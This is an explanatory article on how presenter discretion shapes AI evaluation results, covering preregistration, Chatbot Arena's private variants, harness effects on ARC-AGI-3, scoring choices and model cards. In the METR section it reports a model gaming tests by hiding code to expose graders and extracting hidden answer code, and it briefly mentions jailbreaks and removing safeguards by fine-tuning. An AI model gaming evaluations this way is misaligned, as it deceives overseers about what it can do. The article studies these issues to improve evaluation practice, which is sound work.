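# Preregistered evaluations and fixed reporting formats for frontier AI models

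## What model reports contain and what preregistration adds

Companies that release AI models usually publish a model report describing each new model and the tests it went through. These reports are also called model cards, system cards or safety cards. The term "model card" comes from a 2019 proposal by Mitchell and colleagues. Developers of frontier models, the most capable models of their time, use the reports to show what a model can do. They also cite the test results to support claims about how dangerous the model is, as McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) observe in *STREAM (ChemBio)*.

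The developer decides which tests to run, how to run them and which results to report. This freedom, called presenter discretion, makes it hard for a reader to tell a representative result from a flattering one. Reporting formats and preregistration can limit it. A reporting format is a fixed list of items that a report must contain, such as a template or checklist. Preregistration means recording a study's questions, methods and planned analysis, with a date that others can check, before anyone knows the results. Medicine and psychology adopted preregistration years ago. In AI, even ordinary testing practice is unsettled. NIST, the US standards agency, wrote in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (January 2026) that consistent practices are "only beginning to emerge".

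### From a finished model to a printed score

Anthropic released the language model Claude Opus 5 in July 2026, and its *System Card* (2026) for the model runs to more than 190 pages. The chapters cover chemical and biological weapons, the automation of AI research, cyberattacks, harmful requests, the model's honesty and conduct, and its possible welfare. The final chapter reports results from more than thirty tests of general capabilities. Anthropic ran most of the evaluations itself.

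A much smaller example, with invented figures, shows how a single number gets into such a document. Suppose a developer has finished training a model and wants to know how well it can troubleshoot failed biology experiments. The developer picks a test of 500 short-answer questions, each with a marking key. This is an evaluation, a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves. It is also a benchmark, because the questions and the scoring rule stay the same from model to model. Usage of these terms varies. NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from a measurement network of nine countries and the European Union, uses "evaluation" to mean a single set of tasks, while other writers call that a benchmark and use "evaluation" for the testing as a whole.

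Next the developer sets the model up. A language model needs a harness, which is software that supplies each question, provides tools and memory if the test allows them, and collects the answers. The developer also has to decide how much effort to put into elicitation, which is the use of prompting, tools, computing budget and fine-tuning (further training for a particular purpose) to draw out what a model can do. A model that fails on a bare question may succeed when given a worked example and more time to reason.

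After the model answers the 500 questions, a second language model often marks the free-text answers by comparing each one with the key. Say it accepts 310 answers, or 62 percent. That figure means little without a baseline score to compare it with. If biologists with doctorates average 65 percent on the same questions, the model looks slightly weaker than an expert. But the three-point gap is within the 95 percent margin of error, which is about four points either way for 500 questions. The developer writes "62 percent, below expert level" in the model report.

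### Where the developer chooses

The developer could have reached a different number at almost every step. The same project might produce these four results from the same 500 questions.

| How the developer runs and scores the test | Correct answers | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Release version, refusals count as wrong | 310 of 500 | 62% |
| Release version, refusals left out | 310 of 440 | 70% |
| Version without safeguards | 355 of 500 | 71% |
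| Release version, ten attempts, one right answer is enough | 400 of 500 | 80% |

Three of the four are above the biologists' 65 percent. A developer could print any one of them without writing anything false. The choices behind such differences, and a few that the table leaves out, are these:

- Which tests to run. Carro, Burnell and colleagues, in *PREP-Eval*, find that recent system cards from the largest developers contain very little on why the developer selected these benchmarks, or on whether it tried others and left them out. The usual justification is that a benchmark is popular. Anthropic, for its part, writes that it may skip costly studies such as uplift trials, which measure how much a model helps people with a task, for models that do not advance the frontier, because the results would be unlikely to change its risk assessment. Developers also alter tests. OpenAI turned a multiple-choice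 benchmark on laboratory protocols into open-ended questions for its o3 report, which may well have improved it, but McCaslin and colleagues point out that readers can follow such a change only if the developer documents it.
- Which version of the model to test. Developers save snapshots during training, and some keep a "helpful-only" version that has no safeguards against harmful requests. Anthropic's default for the Opus 5 card is the final snapshot with safeguards. One underlying model can also reach customers in more than one form: Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers two configurations of a single model that differ in their safeguards.
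- How to elicit. Prompts, tools and the amount of reasoning all count here. So does the company that hosts the model, since, as NAAIMES warns, the same model can have materially different capabilities on different providers' servers.
- How to score. The developer settles what a refusal is worth, how many attempts the model gets and how to combine them, and who or what does the marking. An average over ten attempts shows typical performance; credit for any success in ten is closer to what a persistent user could get.
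- What to compare with. The developer picks the rival models, the date of their scores and the human baseline. McCaslin and colleagues note that some reports contain claims of performance "above human average" with no clear account of how expert the humans were.
- Which results to print. This includes whether the report has error margins, and whether runs that the developer tried and abandoned appear anywhere.

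Three snapshots, five prompts, two harnesses and three scoring rules give a developer 90 possible scores for one test. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, describes choices multiplying in the same way in behavioural experiments on language models, where trying another configuration takes seconds and costs pennies, and the discarded ones don't appear in the published paper. Vaccaro considers ordinary benchmarking less exposed to this problem, because fixed test sets and standard metrics leave fewer options open. Frontier developers are probably somewhere in between, because the questions are often fixed but the developer chooses the versions, harnesses and computing budgets.

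### High scores to sell, low scores to reassure

Commercial developers have an obvious incentive to make their systems look good. Carro and colleagues describe several ways they can do this: report only the benchmarks on which the system does well, test it on data it saw in training, compare it with rivals only when the comparison is favourable, or pick the most flattering metric. All of these raise the reported score, or at least raise it relative to competitors' scores.

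The incentive to score high reverses in dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model could help cause severe harm, for example with biological weapons or cyberattacks. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) breaks the usual procedure into steps. The developer works out how the model could cause harm, designs tasks that stand in for the harmful activity, and tries to get the model to do them. If the model succeeds, the developer acts, for example by holding back the release. If it fails, the developer infers that the model probably lacks the dangerous capability and is safe to deploy. That inference holds only if the developer tried hard enough to elicit the capability. Weak elicitation produces a false negative, in which a capable model looks incapable and the developer avoids a delay.

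A developer can also easily produce low scores by using a terse prompt, providing no tools and testing a version trained to refuse. McCaslin and colleagues count reporting results only for models with safeguards as selective testing, since the model may then look less dangerous than it would be if someone bypassed the safeguards. Car makers have the same incentive to produce low results in exhaust tests, and McCaslin and colleagues cite Volkswagen's manipulation of its diesel emissions data as a warning.

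Anthropic makes both kinds of claim in the Opus 5 card. The model sets records on several outside benchmarks, and Anthropic judges that it does not cross CB-2, the company's threshold for a model that could replace the rare specialists a well-resourced team would need to develop a novel chemical or biological weapon. On the automated tests in this field, Opus 5 did about as well as Claude Mythos 5, another Anthropic model, and slightly better on some. Anthropic cites additional evidence that Mythos 5 is still stronger, and concludes from this evidence that Opus 5 is below the threshold. This may well be right, but readers of the card have trouble judging whether Anthropic would have given the additional evidence the same weight had it pointed the other way. A rule for weighing the evidence, dated before the tests, would help them judge this.

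The honest setting to report therefore depends on the claim. A buyer judging usefulness wants results from the version on sale, at ordinary settings. To support a claim that the model is not dangerous, the cautious choice is to test the version without safeguards, using the best elicitation the developer can manage. In the biology example, that means 62 percent for the brochure and at least 71 percent for the risk assessment. A developer that reports 80 percent in the brochure and 62 percent in the risk assessment has chosen the setting that favours it both times.

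None of this shows that developers cheat. McCaslin and colleagues say that companies have sometimes tuned model variants to particular benchmarks or used rivals' outdated scores in general capability testing, but they raise similar conduct in safety testing only as a future possibility. Some omissions must result from haste because, as they also note, people write these reports on tight commercial schedules, with many internal teams and outside testers working under time pressure.

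### A format, an outside tester or a plan

A reporting format applies once the results are in. For the biology test, it would require the developer to report the exact model version, the number of questions, the treatment of refusals and the source of the baseline. This prevents vagueness and catches honest omissions, but it does little to prevent selective reporting. A developer that ran all four variants in the table and chose to report the 62 percent result could fill in every item truthfully for that run. The format could also ask for the number of other variants, but outsiders would have no way to check the answer. Carro and colleagues, who themselves propose a protocol for preregistered evaluations, warn that factsheets completed after an evaluation can give questionable practices a false appearance of quality. McCaslin and colleagues state that their checklist addresses the quality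 of reporting, not the quality of the tests.

An independent institute with no product to sell could run the 500 questions with its own prompts and scoring rule, which in principle removes the developer's incentive from those steps. The institute would still depend on the developer for access, often including access to a version without safeguards. The developer can also control publication. For example, external testers of Opus 5 shared their results with Anthropic, which describes their contributions in its own card. An outside tester who wants attention or another contract can also choose which of 90 scores to report.

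With preregistration, whoever runs the test still makes the choices, but makes them before anyone knows which will give a flattering result. In the usual scientific form, as Carro and colleagues describe it, before collecting data researchers upload their hypotheses, methods and analysis plan to a public repository that stamps the date. They may keep the document hidden until later. For the biology test, the plan might name the final snapshot without safeguards, a particular harness, one attempt per question, refusals marked as wrong and the biologists' 65 percent as the baseline. It might also include a falsification condition, such as that a score above 65 percent would overturn the conclusion that the model is below the danger threshold. If the model then scores 71 percent, the developer can no longer switch quietly to the 62 percent. It can accept the consequence or depart from the plan,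 and it should disclose and explain any departure, which is called a deviation.

Preregistering a bad test does not improve it. If the developer registers weak prompts or a threshold that no current model could reach, the report will match the plan perfectly, and only someone who reads both will see that the result is not reassuring.

The term "preregistration" is also used more loosely. NAAIMES calls it best practice for AI evaluations and describes it as documenting, reviewing and approving the experiments and draft reports of the results before the testers begin setting up the model. This is good discipline within a testing team, but the definition doesn't include a public date stamp, so an outsider would have to trust the team's account of the order of events.

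A dated plan also lets readers distinguish confirmatory analysis, which tests what the researchers specified in advance, from exploratory analysis, which looks for patterns after they have seen the data. In the example, comparing the overall score with the 65 percent baseline is confirmatory. Suppose the developer then divides the 500 questions into 20 topics of 25 and notices that the model gets 80 percent on cell culture. That result is exploratory and quite possibly luck. Even if the model had the same 62 percent chance of answering every question correctly, its best score among the 20 topics would average about 80 percent. To find out whether the model is better at cell culture, the developer needs to test it on new questions on that topic. Nosek, Ebersole and colleagues (2018), in *The preregistration revolution*, call the two activities prediction and postdiction, and argue that confusing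 them makes published findings less credible.

Exploratory work is still valuable. *Ensuring the quality and specificity of preregistrations* notes that many important discoveries began as an unexpected pattern. The purpose of preregistration is to make clear which results were exploratory and which were planned. Ledgerwood (2018), in *The preregistration revolution needs to distinguish between predictions and analyses*, distinguishes between registering a prediction that follows from a theory and registering an analysis plan to limit false positives. This distinction is useful for AI evaluation because a developer testing a new model seldom has a theory to test and may have no idea what the score will be. The developer can still commit in advance to the model version, settings, scoring rule and threshold, and most of the choices listed above are of this kind.

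## How the choice of test, setting and comparison changes a result

Suppose a model has a 70 percent chance of answering each of 500 questions correctly, independently of the others. Its score would average 70 percent over many runs, but the score on a single run would usually be a little higher or lower. The typical size of this difference, called the standard error, is the square root of 0.7 × 0.3 / 500, or about 2.05 percentage points.

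Suppose a developer has ten variants of a model, each with a true score of 70 percent, and runs each variant once but reports only the best score. The highest of ten such scores is on average 1.54 standard errors above the true value, so the developer would report about 73.2 percent on average. The overstatement grows quickly with the first few variants and slowly after that.

| Variants tested | Best score, in standard errors above the true value | Average overstatement, in points |
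|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 2.4 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 3.2 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 3.8 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 4.6 |

A difference of three points is often enough to decide a ranking. Suppose one developer runs its model ten times and reports the best score, while a rival runs an equally good model once. Each of the eleven scores is equally likely to be the highest, and ten of them belong to the first developer, so it comes out ahead 91 percent of the time.

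These figures assume independent scores, but variants of one model tend to fail on the same hard questions. Luck that all ten variants share doesn't affect which one scores highest, so if shared luck accounts for half the variance, the expected overstatement falls from 3.2 points to 2.2. Real variants also differ in ability. If their true abilities vary as much as their luck does, the best of ten will score about 4.5 points above the average variant. Roughly half of that lead reflects higher ability, and the rest will disappear, on average, when the developer retests the winner on new questions.

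A developer that wants a low score can instead report the lowest of several runs. In the biology example, where experts average 65 percent, a model with a true rate of 67 percent is slightly better than the experts. On average, the lowest of ten runs would score 63.8 percent, which would make the model look slightly worse.

Selection also produces false discoveries. Researchers often call a difference statistically significant if luck alone would produce one at least as large no more than 5 percent of the time. Across ten independent tests with no real differences, the chance of at least one false positive at that threshold is about 40 percent (1 − 0.95^10).

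Running many tests causes trouble even for an honest developer. If each of ten danger tests gives a false alarm 5 percent of the time, 40 percent of harmless models will set off at least one. The developer then has a good reason to discount a single alarm, but an outsider will struggle to tell that reason from an excuse. Lowering each test's false-alarm rate to 0.5 percent would bring the overall rate down to about 5 percent, but the tests would then miss more dangerous models.

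### Twenty benchmarks and ten wins

The choice of benchmarks can have a larger effect than the choice of runs. Suppose two companies with equally good models compare them on 20 benchmarks of 500 questions each. Ignoring ties, each company can expect to win about ten and has a better than 99 percent chance of winning at least five. If each publishes only the benchmarks it won, each will have a table in which its own model wins every comparison.

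At the 70 percent success rate used above, the average winning margin would be about 2.3 points, and a company's largest lead would be about 5.4. The company was almost certain to have enough wins for a table of this kind, but a reader who assumes the ten printed benchmarks are the whole comparison will calculate that equal models had a 1 in 1,024 chance of producing ten wins out of ten. Error margins would help a little, because most of the leads would fall inside them, but the reader would still not know about the ten losses left out of the table.

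### Private variants on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena is a public leaderboard that began in 2023. A visitor types a prompt, sees answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. LMArena, which runs the site, converts these votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method that estimates each competitor's strength from pairwise results and accounts for the strength of its opponents. Voters prefer a model with a 100-point lead about 64 percent of the time, and one with a 17-point lead about 52 percent of the time.

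Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, examined about two million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. They found that some companies tested several unreleased variants at once under false names and did not have to publish every score. In tests run between January and March 2025, shortly before Meta released its Llama 4 models, they counted 27 private variants from Meta and ten from Google. Meta had 16 more on the Arena's separate leaderboard for image tasks. No academic laboratory had any. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. The team began the study after noticing that the Arena seemed to show voters one of Cohere's models less often than commercial rivals' models.

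The Bradley-Terry method assumes that each score is an unbiased estimate of a model's strength. Singh and colleagues argue that a company breaks this assumption when it submits several variants and publishes only the best score, because the expected maximum of several estimates is higher than the expected value of any one of them. In a simulation, they showed that a weaker family of models can outrank a stronger one if only the weaker family's developer may test privately and choose which variant to publish.

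They also ran an experiment on the live site in March 2025, submitting two identical copies of a small Cohere model, Aya-Vision-8B, without telling the Arena that the copies were identical. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with margins of roughly 20 points either way, and four other models ranked between them. They then submitted two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B, both of which had done well in internal tests. These scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

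In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena, the leaderboard's operator, disputes both the size of the effect and the charge of favouritism. It says that its policy on testing unreleased models has been public since March 2024, that any provider can submit as many variants as capacity allows, and that large laboratories submit more because they develop more models. By its count, it had helped Cohere evaluate nine unreleased models in 2025, two to three times as many as companies such as OpenAI or xAI. LMArena also correctly points out that the margins of error for the identical copies overlap. With margins this wide, a 17-point gap between two identical models is unremarkable, but a developer that can submit twice and keep the higher score still benefits from it.

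Singh and colleagues and LMArena disagree most about how much a developer can gain by testing several variants. Singh and colleagues report inconsistent figures for their simulation. They give a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in a summary of findings, but about 50 points from 20 variants in the main text. LMArena objects that the result depends on how widely the simulated scores vary, and that the researchers chose this spread arbitrarily. It estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which shrinks towards zero as new votes arrive.

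A rough calculation supports LMArena on the effect of luck alone. With 3,000 votes, the standard error of an Arena score is about 6 points, so the best of 50 identical models would gain about 14 points. For a developer to gain 50 points by testing 20 variants, the variants' scores would need a standard deviation of about 27 points. Identical models wouldn't vary that much, but different variants might, since the two versions of Aya-Vision-32B scored 38 points apart, though some of that gap is luck. The larger figures are therefore plausible only if the variants really differ in how well they please Arena voters.

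LMArena defends letting developers test several variants and release the best, arguing that a good benchmark should help them find their best model and that any substantial gain must come from a better model. This argument holds if what pleases Arena voters also makes the model more useful elsewhere, and if the developer releases the variant it tested. Even then, a company that chose from 27 variants has an advantage over one that submitted a single model, so the complaint about comparison remains. The software developer Simon Willison was similarly dissatisfied with an earlier reply, in which LMArena stressed that it publishes scores only for the model a company releases. That rule prevents a company from advertising a discarded variant's score, but the company can still use the scores to decide which variant to release.

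Repeated testing also benefits the company by giving it more of the prompts that visitors type. When Singh and colleagues went from testing one variant to three, their share of prompts rose from 5.9 to 19.4 percent. In a separate experiment, raising the share of Arena data in a model's training mixture from zero to 70 percent increased its win rate on a related benchmark, ArenaHard, from 23.5 to 49.9 percent. LMArena replies that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 items graded by a language model, so the result may not carry over to human votes.

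Singh and colleagues want the Arena to publish every score permanently, including those of private variants, and to limit how many variants each company may test at once, for example to three. LMArena plans a milder rule, under which it will label a released model's score "provisional" if the company tested more than ten models in parallel before the release. The label will stay until the released model has collected 2,000 new votes. If the site pools old and new votes, adding 2,000 new votes to 2,000 old ones would halve the part of the score that came from lucky early votes. The label would not address real differences among the variants or the losing scores, which stay private.

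The Llama 4 release shows that a leaderboard rank can belong to a different model from the one released. In early April 2025 Meta's Maverick model rose to second place on the Arena, which puzzled users because their copies did not seem that good. According to a press article, *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*, TechCrunch noted that Meta had entered a slightly different version, "optimized for conversationality". A buyer looking up Maverick's rank was therefore seeing the score of a model that was not available. LMArena says it has always published results only for publicly available models, which seems to conflict with this account. Its September 2025 policy page limits the leaderboard to generally available models.

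### A search for selective reporting

The conduct of a few companies on one leaderboard, Chatbot Arena, does not establish that developers generally inflate benchmark results. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), Ho, Denain and colleagues looked for a wider effect and did not find a clear one. They work at Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, and at Google DeepMind, which paid for the study.

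Ho and colleagues put models and benchmarks on one scale. Each model has a capability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α. The predicted score is σ(α(C − D)), where σ is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 100 percent. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty has a predicted score of 50 percent, and the slope determines how quickly scores rise with capability. They fitted these values to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which let them compare models that had never been tested on the same benchmark.

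To look for gaming, the researchers compared benchmarks on which at least one of eight large developers had publicly reported a result with benchmarks on which none had. They kept only benchmarks from 2024 or later so that the two groups would be similar in difficulty. This left nine reported and ten unreported benchmarks. They then estimated each model's capability separately from each group. If developers train towards the benchmarks they advertise, or advertise the ones on which they do well, the estimates from the reported group should be higher.

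Models looked slightly better on it, by 0.12 units on average. To see whether this could be chance, Ho and colleagues repeatedly divided the benchmarks at random and measured the difference each time. They did this with many different anchors (the anchor is the benchmark that fixes the scale). The p-values, the share of random divisions with a difference at least as large as the observed one, ranged from 0.10 to 0.37. None was below the usual limit of 0.05, and they conclude that there is no statistically significant evidence of developers optimising for benchmarks or reporting them strategically.

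The result is evidence against a large, general bias, but weaker evidence against a small one, because nineteen benchmarks don't allow much precision. Judging from the p-values, the difference would have had to be perhaps one and a half to two times larger to be statistically significant. A difference of 0.12 units is not trivial when competitors are close. Ho and colleagues put the gap between OpenAI's o3 and its successor GPT-5 at 0.14 units, and the ten best models within about 0.2 units of one another.

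The test was also blind to several kinds of selection:

- Choices made within a benchmark. If a developer picks the best of ten variants or the most flattering harness, the score goes up without moving the benchmark from one group to the other. Where a model had scores from several settings, Ho and colleagues themselves kept the highest.
- Choices by one developer. A benchmark counts as reported for everyone as soon as any of the eight reports it, so a company that prints only its own wins may leave no trace.
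- Scores that developers did not produce. Epoch ran some of the benchmarks itself and took others from outside sources. Such scores can show whether a developer trained towards a benchmark, but they miss anything the developer did when running or reporting its own tests.

Ho and colleagues found no detectable average effect across the 38 benchmarks, but these did not include Chatbot Arena, where some companies chose from many private variants. The two findings are therefore consistent. The result from Ho and colleagues offers some reassurance about the field as a whole, but little about a particular table in a model report.

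### One model under two harnesses

A developer can get very different scores from one variant of a model on one benchmark. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar, turn-based puzzle games without instructions, so the model has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026), ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, reported results for OpenAI's newest public model with two harnesses and six levels of reasoning effort. It tested the model on a set of games that it does not fully publish.

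| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The harnesses differ mainly in what the model retains. With the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter keeps the model's private reasoning from one request to the next and uses compaction, which condenses a long conversation so that the model can continue from it. Astra scored 99.9 percent with the Provider Adapter and no reasoning effort, compared with 62.7 percent with the Standard harness and maximum reasoning effort. The higher-scoring run also cost less, at about $19,000 rather than $26,000.

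There is a reasonable case for each harness. ARC Prize uses the Standard one because it gives every company's model the same simple interface, so that differences in score come from the models. It also thinks a truly general system should be able to manage its own notes. OpenAI made the opposite case two months earlier, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026). It had found that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI trains its models to work with their earlier reasoning available, and its products keep it available. When OpenAI turned on retained reasoning and compaction, the score of an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent on the public games, while the model produced about a sixth as much output.

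OpenAI had an interest in finding a harness that suited its model, and it reported the improvement only for its own model. The explanation is still convincing, because a score from a harness that discards a model's reasoning is a poor guide to how the model performs in a product that keeps that reasoning. For a comparison between companies, the fairest approach is probably to publish both results with clear labels, as ARC Prize now does.

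Reports of a score can easily drop the label that identifies its harness. The launch page, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, gives the 99.9 percent near the top and says that the model "saturates" the benchmark. According to TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, the press widely compared Astra's 99.9 percent with 7.8 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, and TNW acknowledges that its own launch coverage did the same. But Sol's score came from the Standard harness, and Astra's came from a different one. With the Standard harness for both models, the score rises from 7.8 to 62.7 percent, or 55 points. The other 37 points of the apparent gain come from the change of harness.

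The choice of human baseline also affects how a result looks. Sol's score of 38.3 percent reflects how many actions it needed compared with people, not just the share of games it solved. ARC Prize says that humans can solve 100 percent of the games, which makes Sol's score look poor. OpenAI estimates from records of human play that the average tester would score 48 percent on the same measure as Sol. The result could be described as either "well below the human 100 percent" or "ten points below the average tester", so a report that gives either comparison should state what the human figure measures.

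### Deciding what counts as correct

Scoring rules can change both a model's score and how much progress models appear to have made. The Virology Capabilities Test measures how well a model can troubleshoot laboratory work with viruses. On a version with one right answer to each question, OpenAI's o1 and o3 both scored 59 percent. On the harder version, which requires a model to pick out every correct statement in a list, o3 scored 44 percent and o1 scored 35 percent. An audit of developers' model reports pointed out this difference.

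Scores were higher on the single-answer version, and someone who saw only those results would conclude that the newer model was no better at this kind of work. On the harder version, where the model had to pick every correct statement, there was a nine-point gap between the models. The likely reason is that the single-answer version rewards guessing and elimination. With five options, random guessing has a 1 in 5 chance of finding the one right answer, but only a 1 in 31 chance of finding exactly the right set of statements. A developer that wanted to show that little had changed since the last release would prefer the single-answer result, and could report it accurately. Human scores also need to come from the same version as the model's, or the comparison with experts will be wrong too.

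A much larger spread appeared in June 2026, when METR (2026), an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, tested GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long skilled people take, that the model completes half the time. Sol cheated often, and METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same kind of harness. In some tasks Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to expose the tests that METR would use to mark it, and in another it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

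The estimate then depended on what METR did with those attempts:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

The model is the same in every row, yet the highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest. Leaving out the attempts that involved cheating removes all the data for several of the long tasks from which METR learns most about a capable model, and the upper end of the interval is then 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work. Counting cheating as success would measure how often the model gets a passing mark by any means, but not whether it can do the work.

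Before it saw these results, METR already had a rule that cheating counts as failure. Without such a rule, a developer or evaluator could have picked whichever way of counting cheating suited its argument. The rule determined which number came first, but METR says that none of the three is a robust measure of Sol's capabilities. METR relied on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend to judge that the model was not far beyond its competitors and could not fully automate AI research. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the post before publication, although METR says it did not change its conclusions as a result.

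METR believes that the harness prompts and the exact wording of the tasks can affect how often a model cheats. A plan that fixed only the marking rule would therefore leave the prompts and wording open, and either could change the result.

### One experiment, 2,430 ways

The cases so far compare two or three settings at a time. Vaccaro tried many more in a simulation of anchoring, people's tendency to let a number they have just seen pull their estimates towards it. For example, people tend to guess that a river is longer if they are first asked whether it is longer than 5,000 kilometres than if they are asked about 500. Psychologists have found this effect many times in humans. Vaccaro wanted to know how much the result for language models would depend on how a researcher set up the experiment.

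The design crossed these choices:

- nine models from three families, Gemini, OpenAI and Llama;
- three system prompts, one giving the model a human-like persona, one offering it an incentive and one with neither;
- three distances between the anchor and a plausible answer;
- three ways of presenting the anchor;
- five estimation questions;
- two rules for outliers, one keeping extreme answers and one removing them.

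These combine to give 2,430 specifications, and Vaccaro calculated an anchoring index for each. An index of zero means the anchor had no effect. On the usual definition, an index of 0.4 means moving the anchor by 100 units moves the typical estimate by 40. Humans generally fall between 0.3 and 0.6.

The results ran from below zero, where estimates moved away from the anchor, to above 1.0, which is stronger anchoring than researchers typically see in people. A researcher could therefore have reported human-like anchoring, no anchoring or reverse anchoring, each from a defensible experiment. Vaccaro points out that a careful-looking study could still mislead. The claim that an effect appears "across three models from different families" is much weaker evidence of robustness if the researcher picked those three from nine after seeing the results. Vaccaro's proposed preregistration template would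 require the researcher to name all the models in advance and report the results for every one.

The simulation does not settle whether language models show anchoring, and Vaccaro does not claim that it does. The range also exaggerates the effect of questionable choices. Some of the spread comes from the models and questions themselves, since the nine models may really behave differently, and so may one model on five different questions. The extreme values among 2,430 results will also include some luck, as the best of 50 runs does. It would help to know how the specifications were distributed across the range once models and questions were held fixed. Vaccaro gives the overall range to show how far a researcher could shift the result, and it does not measure how far the average researcher does.

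Developers could report a range of this kind for their own tests, but running every combination can be expensive in an agentic test, where the model works through a long task with tools. ARC Prize's twelve runs of Astra cost about $358,000 in total.

### Testing only with the safeguards on

Whether a model's safeguards are active is one of the most important settings for a claim about danger. Suppose a model can correctly answer 70 percent of a set of hazardous biology questions but is trained to refuse nine out of ten of them. If refusals count as wrong, it scores 7 percent. A second model with no safeguards and very little ability in biology might also score 7 percent. The two results look the same in a table, although the models present quite different risks.

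The difference appears when the safeguards are bypassed or weakened. A user may find a jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests that gets around the refusals. Someone with access to the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, can fine-tune it to stop refusing. The developer may also relax the safeguards for approved customers. In each case, the first model could go from 7 percent towards 70, while the second would remain harmless.

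Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, argue that developers should therefore test and report both versions. The pair of results is more useful than either alone:

| Without safeguards | With safeguards | What the pair suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | The model probably lacks the capability, if elicitation was good |
| High | Low | The capability exists, and safety depends on the safeguards holding |
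| High | High | The capability exists, and the safeguards do not contain it |

Testing a model only without safeguards can make a well-protected product look more dangerous than it is, and it gives no evidence on whether the safeguards work. A regulator deciding whether the public may use the model needs the result with safeguards. The result without safeguards matters more for deciding how securely the developer must guard the weights, because a thief could remove the safeguards.

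Results with and without safeguards should come from the same questions, harness and scoring rule. Otherwise a developer could compare a weakly elicited run without safeguards to a normal run with them, and the small gap would wrongly suggest that the safeguards hid little capability. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave METR access to the final version and to a "railfree" one, presumably without guardrails. METR did not report separate time horizons for the two in its post, so readers can't tell how much difference the guardrails made.

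## General formats, from model cards to evaluation cards

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018), presented at a conference in January 2019, proposed that developers publish a one- or two-page record with each model, showing how well it performs and what people should use it for. The proposal was a response to failures that came to light only after companies had deployed their models, such as face-recognition systems that made far more errors on darker-skinned women. The format was designed for much simpler models than Claude Opus 5. The paper's two examples were a program that detects smiles in photographs and one that detects toxic comments.

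The card has nine sections. In order, they cover the model's basic details, its intended uses, the factors that may affect its performance, the metrics, the evaluation data, the training data, the results, ethical considerations, and caveats.

Mitchell and colleagues put most weight on breaking the results down by group, and by combinations of groups. An invented example shows why the combinations matter. Suppose a developer tests a smile detector on 400 people, with 100 in each combination of age and sex:

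| Correct answers | Men | Women | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Younger | 98% | 82% | 90% |
| Older | 82% | 98% | 90% |
| All | 90% | 90% | 90% |

A developer who compared men with women, or younger people with older people, would find no difference. The 16-point gap appears only when the four combinations of sex and age are compared. Mitchell and colleagues take the idea from a failed 1976 lawsuit against General Motors. The company hired white women as secretaries and Black men for its factories, so judges who looked at sex and race separately saw no discrimination against Black women. When Mitchell and colleagues tested their own smile detector, the label "smiling" was wrong much more often for older men than for other groups.

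The format still leaves the main choices to the developer, who picks the groups, metrics, thresholds and test data. Mitchell and colleagues ask for reasons, including why the developer preferred these metrics to others, but none of their prompts covers results that the developer obtained and left out. Developers may also adapt the sections or keep training data confidential. Even the smile detector's card has no results by skin type because the dataset had no labels for it, a gap listed in the card's caveats. Mitchell and colleagues conceded that a card's accuracy depends on the integrity of whoever writes it, and doubted that cards would soon be standardised enough to prevent misleading results.

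The format spread widely anyway. *What's documented in AI?* (2024), an analysis of 32,000 model cards, reports that cards moderately affect how often people download a model, so developers may have had some commercial reason to write them.

### From the model to the system

Users' experience of a chatbot depends on its filters and access rules as well as on the trained model. For example, a report on the model alone would leave out the different safeguards of Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1.

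In 2022 Furkan Gursoy and Ioannis Kakadiaris proposed a "system card" for AI used in public-policy decisions. *Eval Factsheets* (Bordes, Ross and colleagues, 2025) describes system cards as documenting a complete AI system, including its training data, its architecture and the setting in which people use it. Frontier developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic now also call their reports on new models system cards.

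The wider subject also changed the document's purpose. Mitchell and colleagues assumed that a developer would write the card after a careful review had found that the benefits of release outweighed the risks, and that users would read it to learn what they were getting. A system card such as the one for Opus 5 presents the developer's evidence for the release decision. Outsiders may judge that decision by the card, so the developer has more reason to be selective about what it includes.

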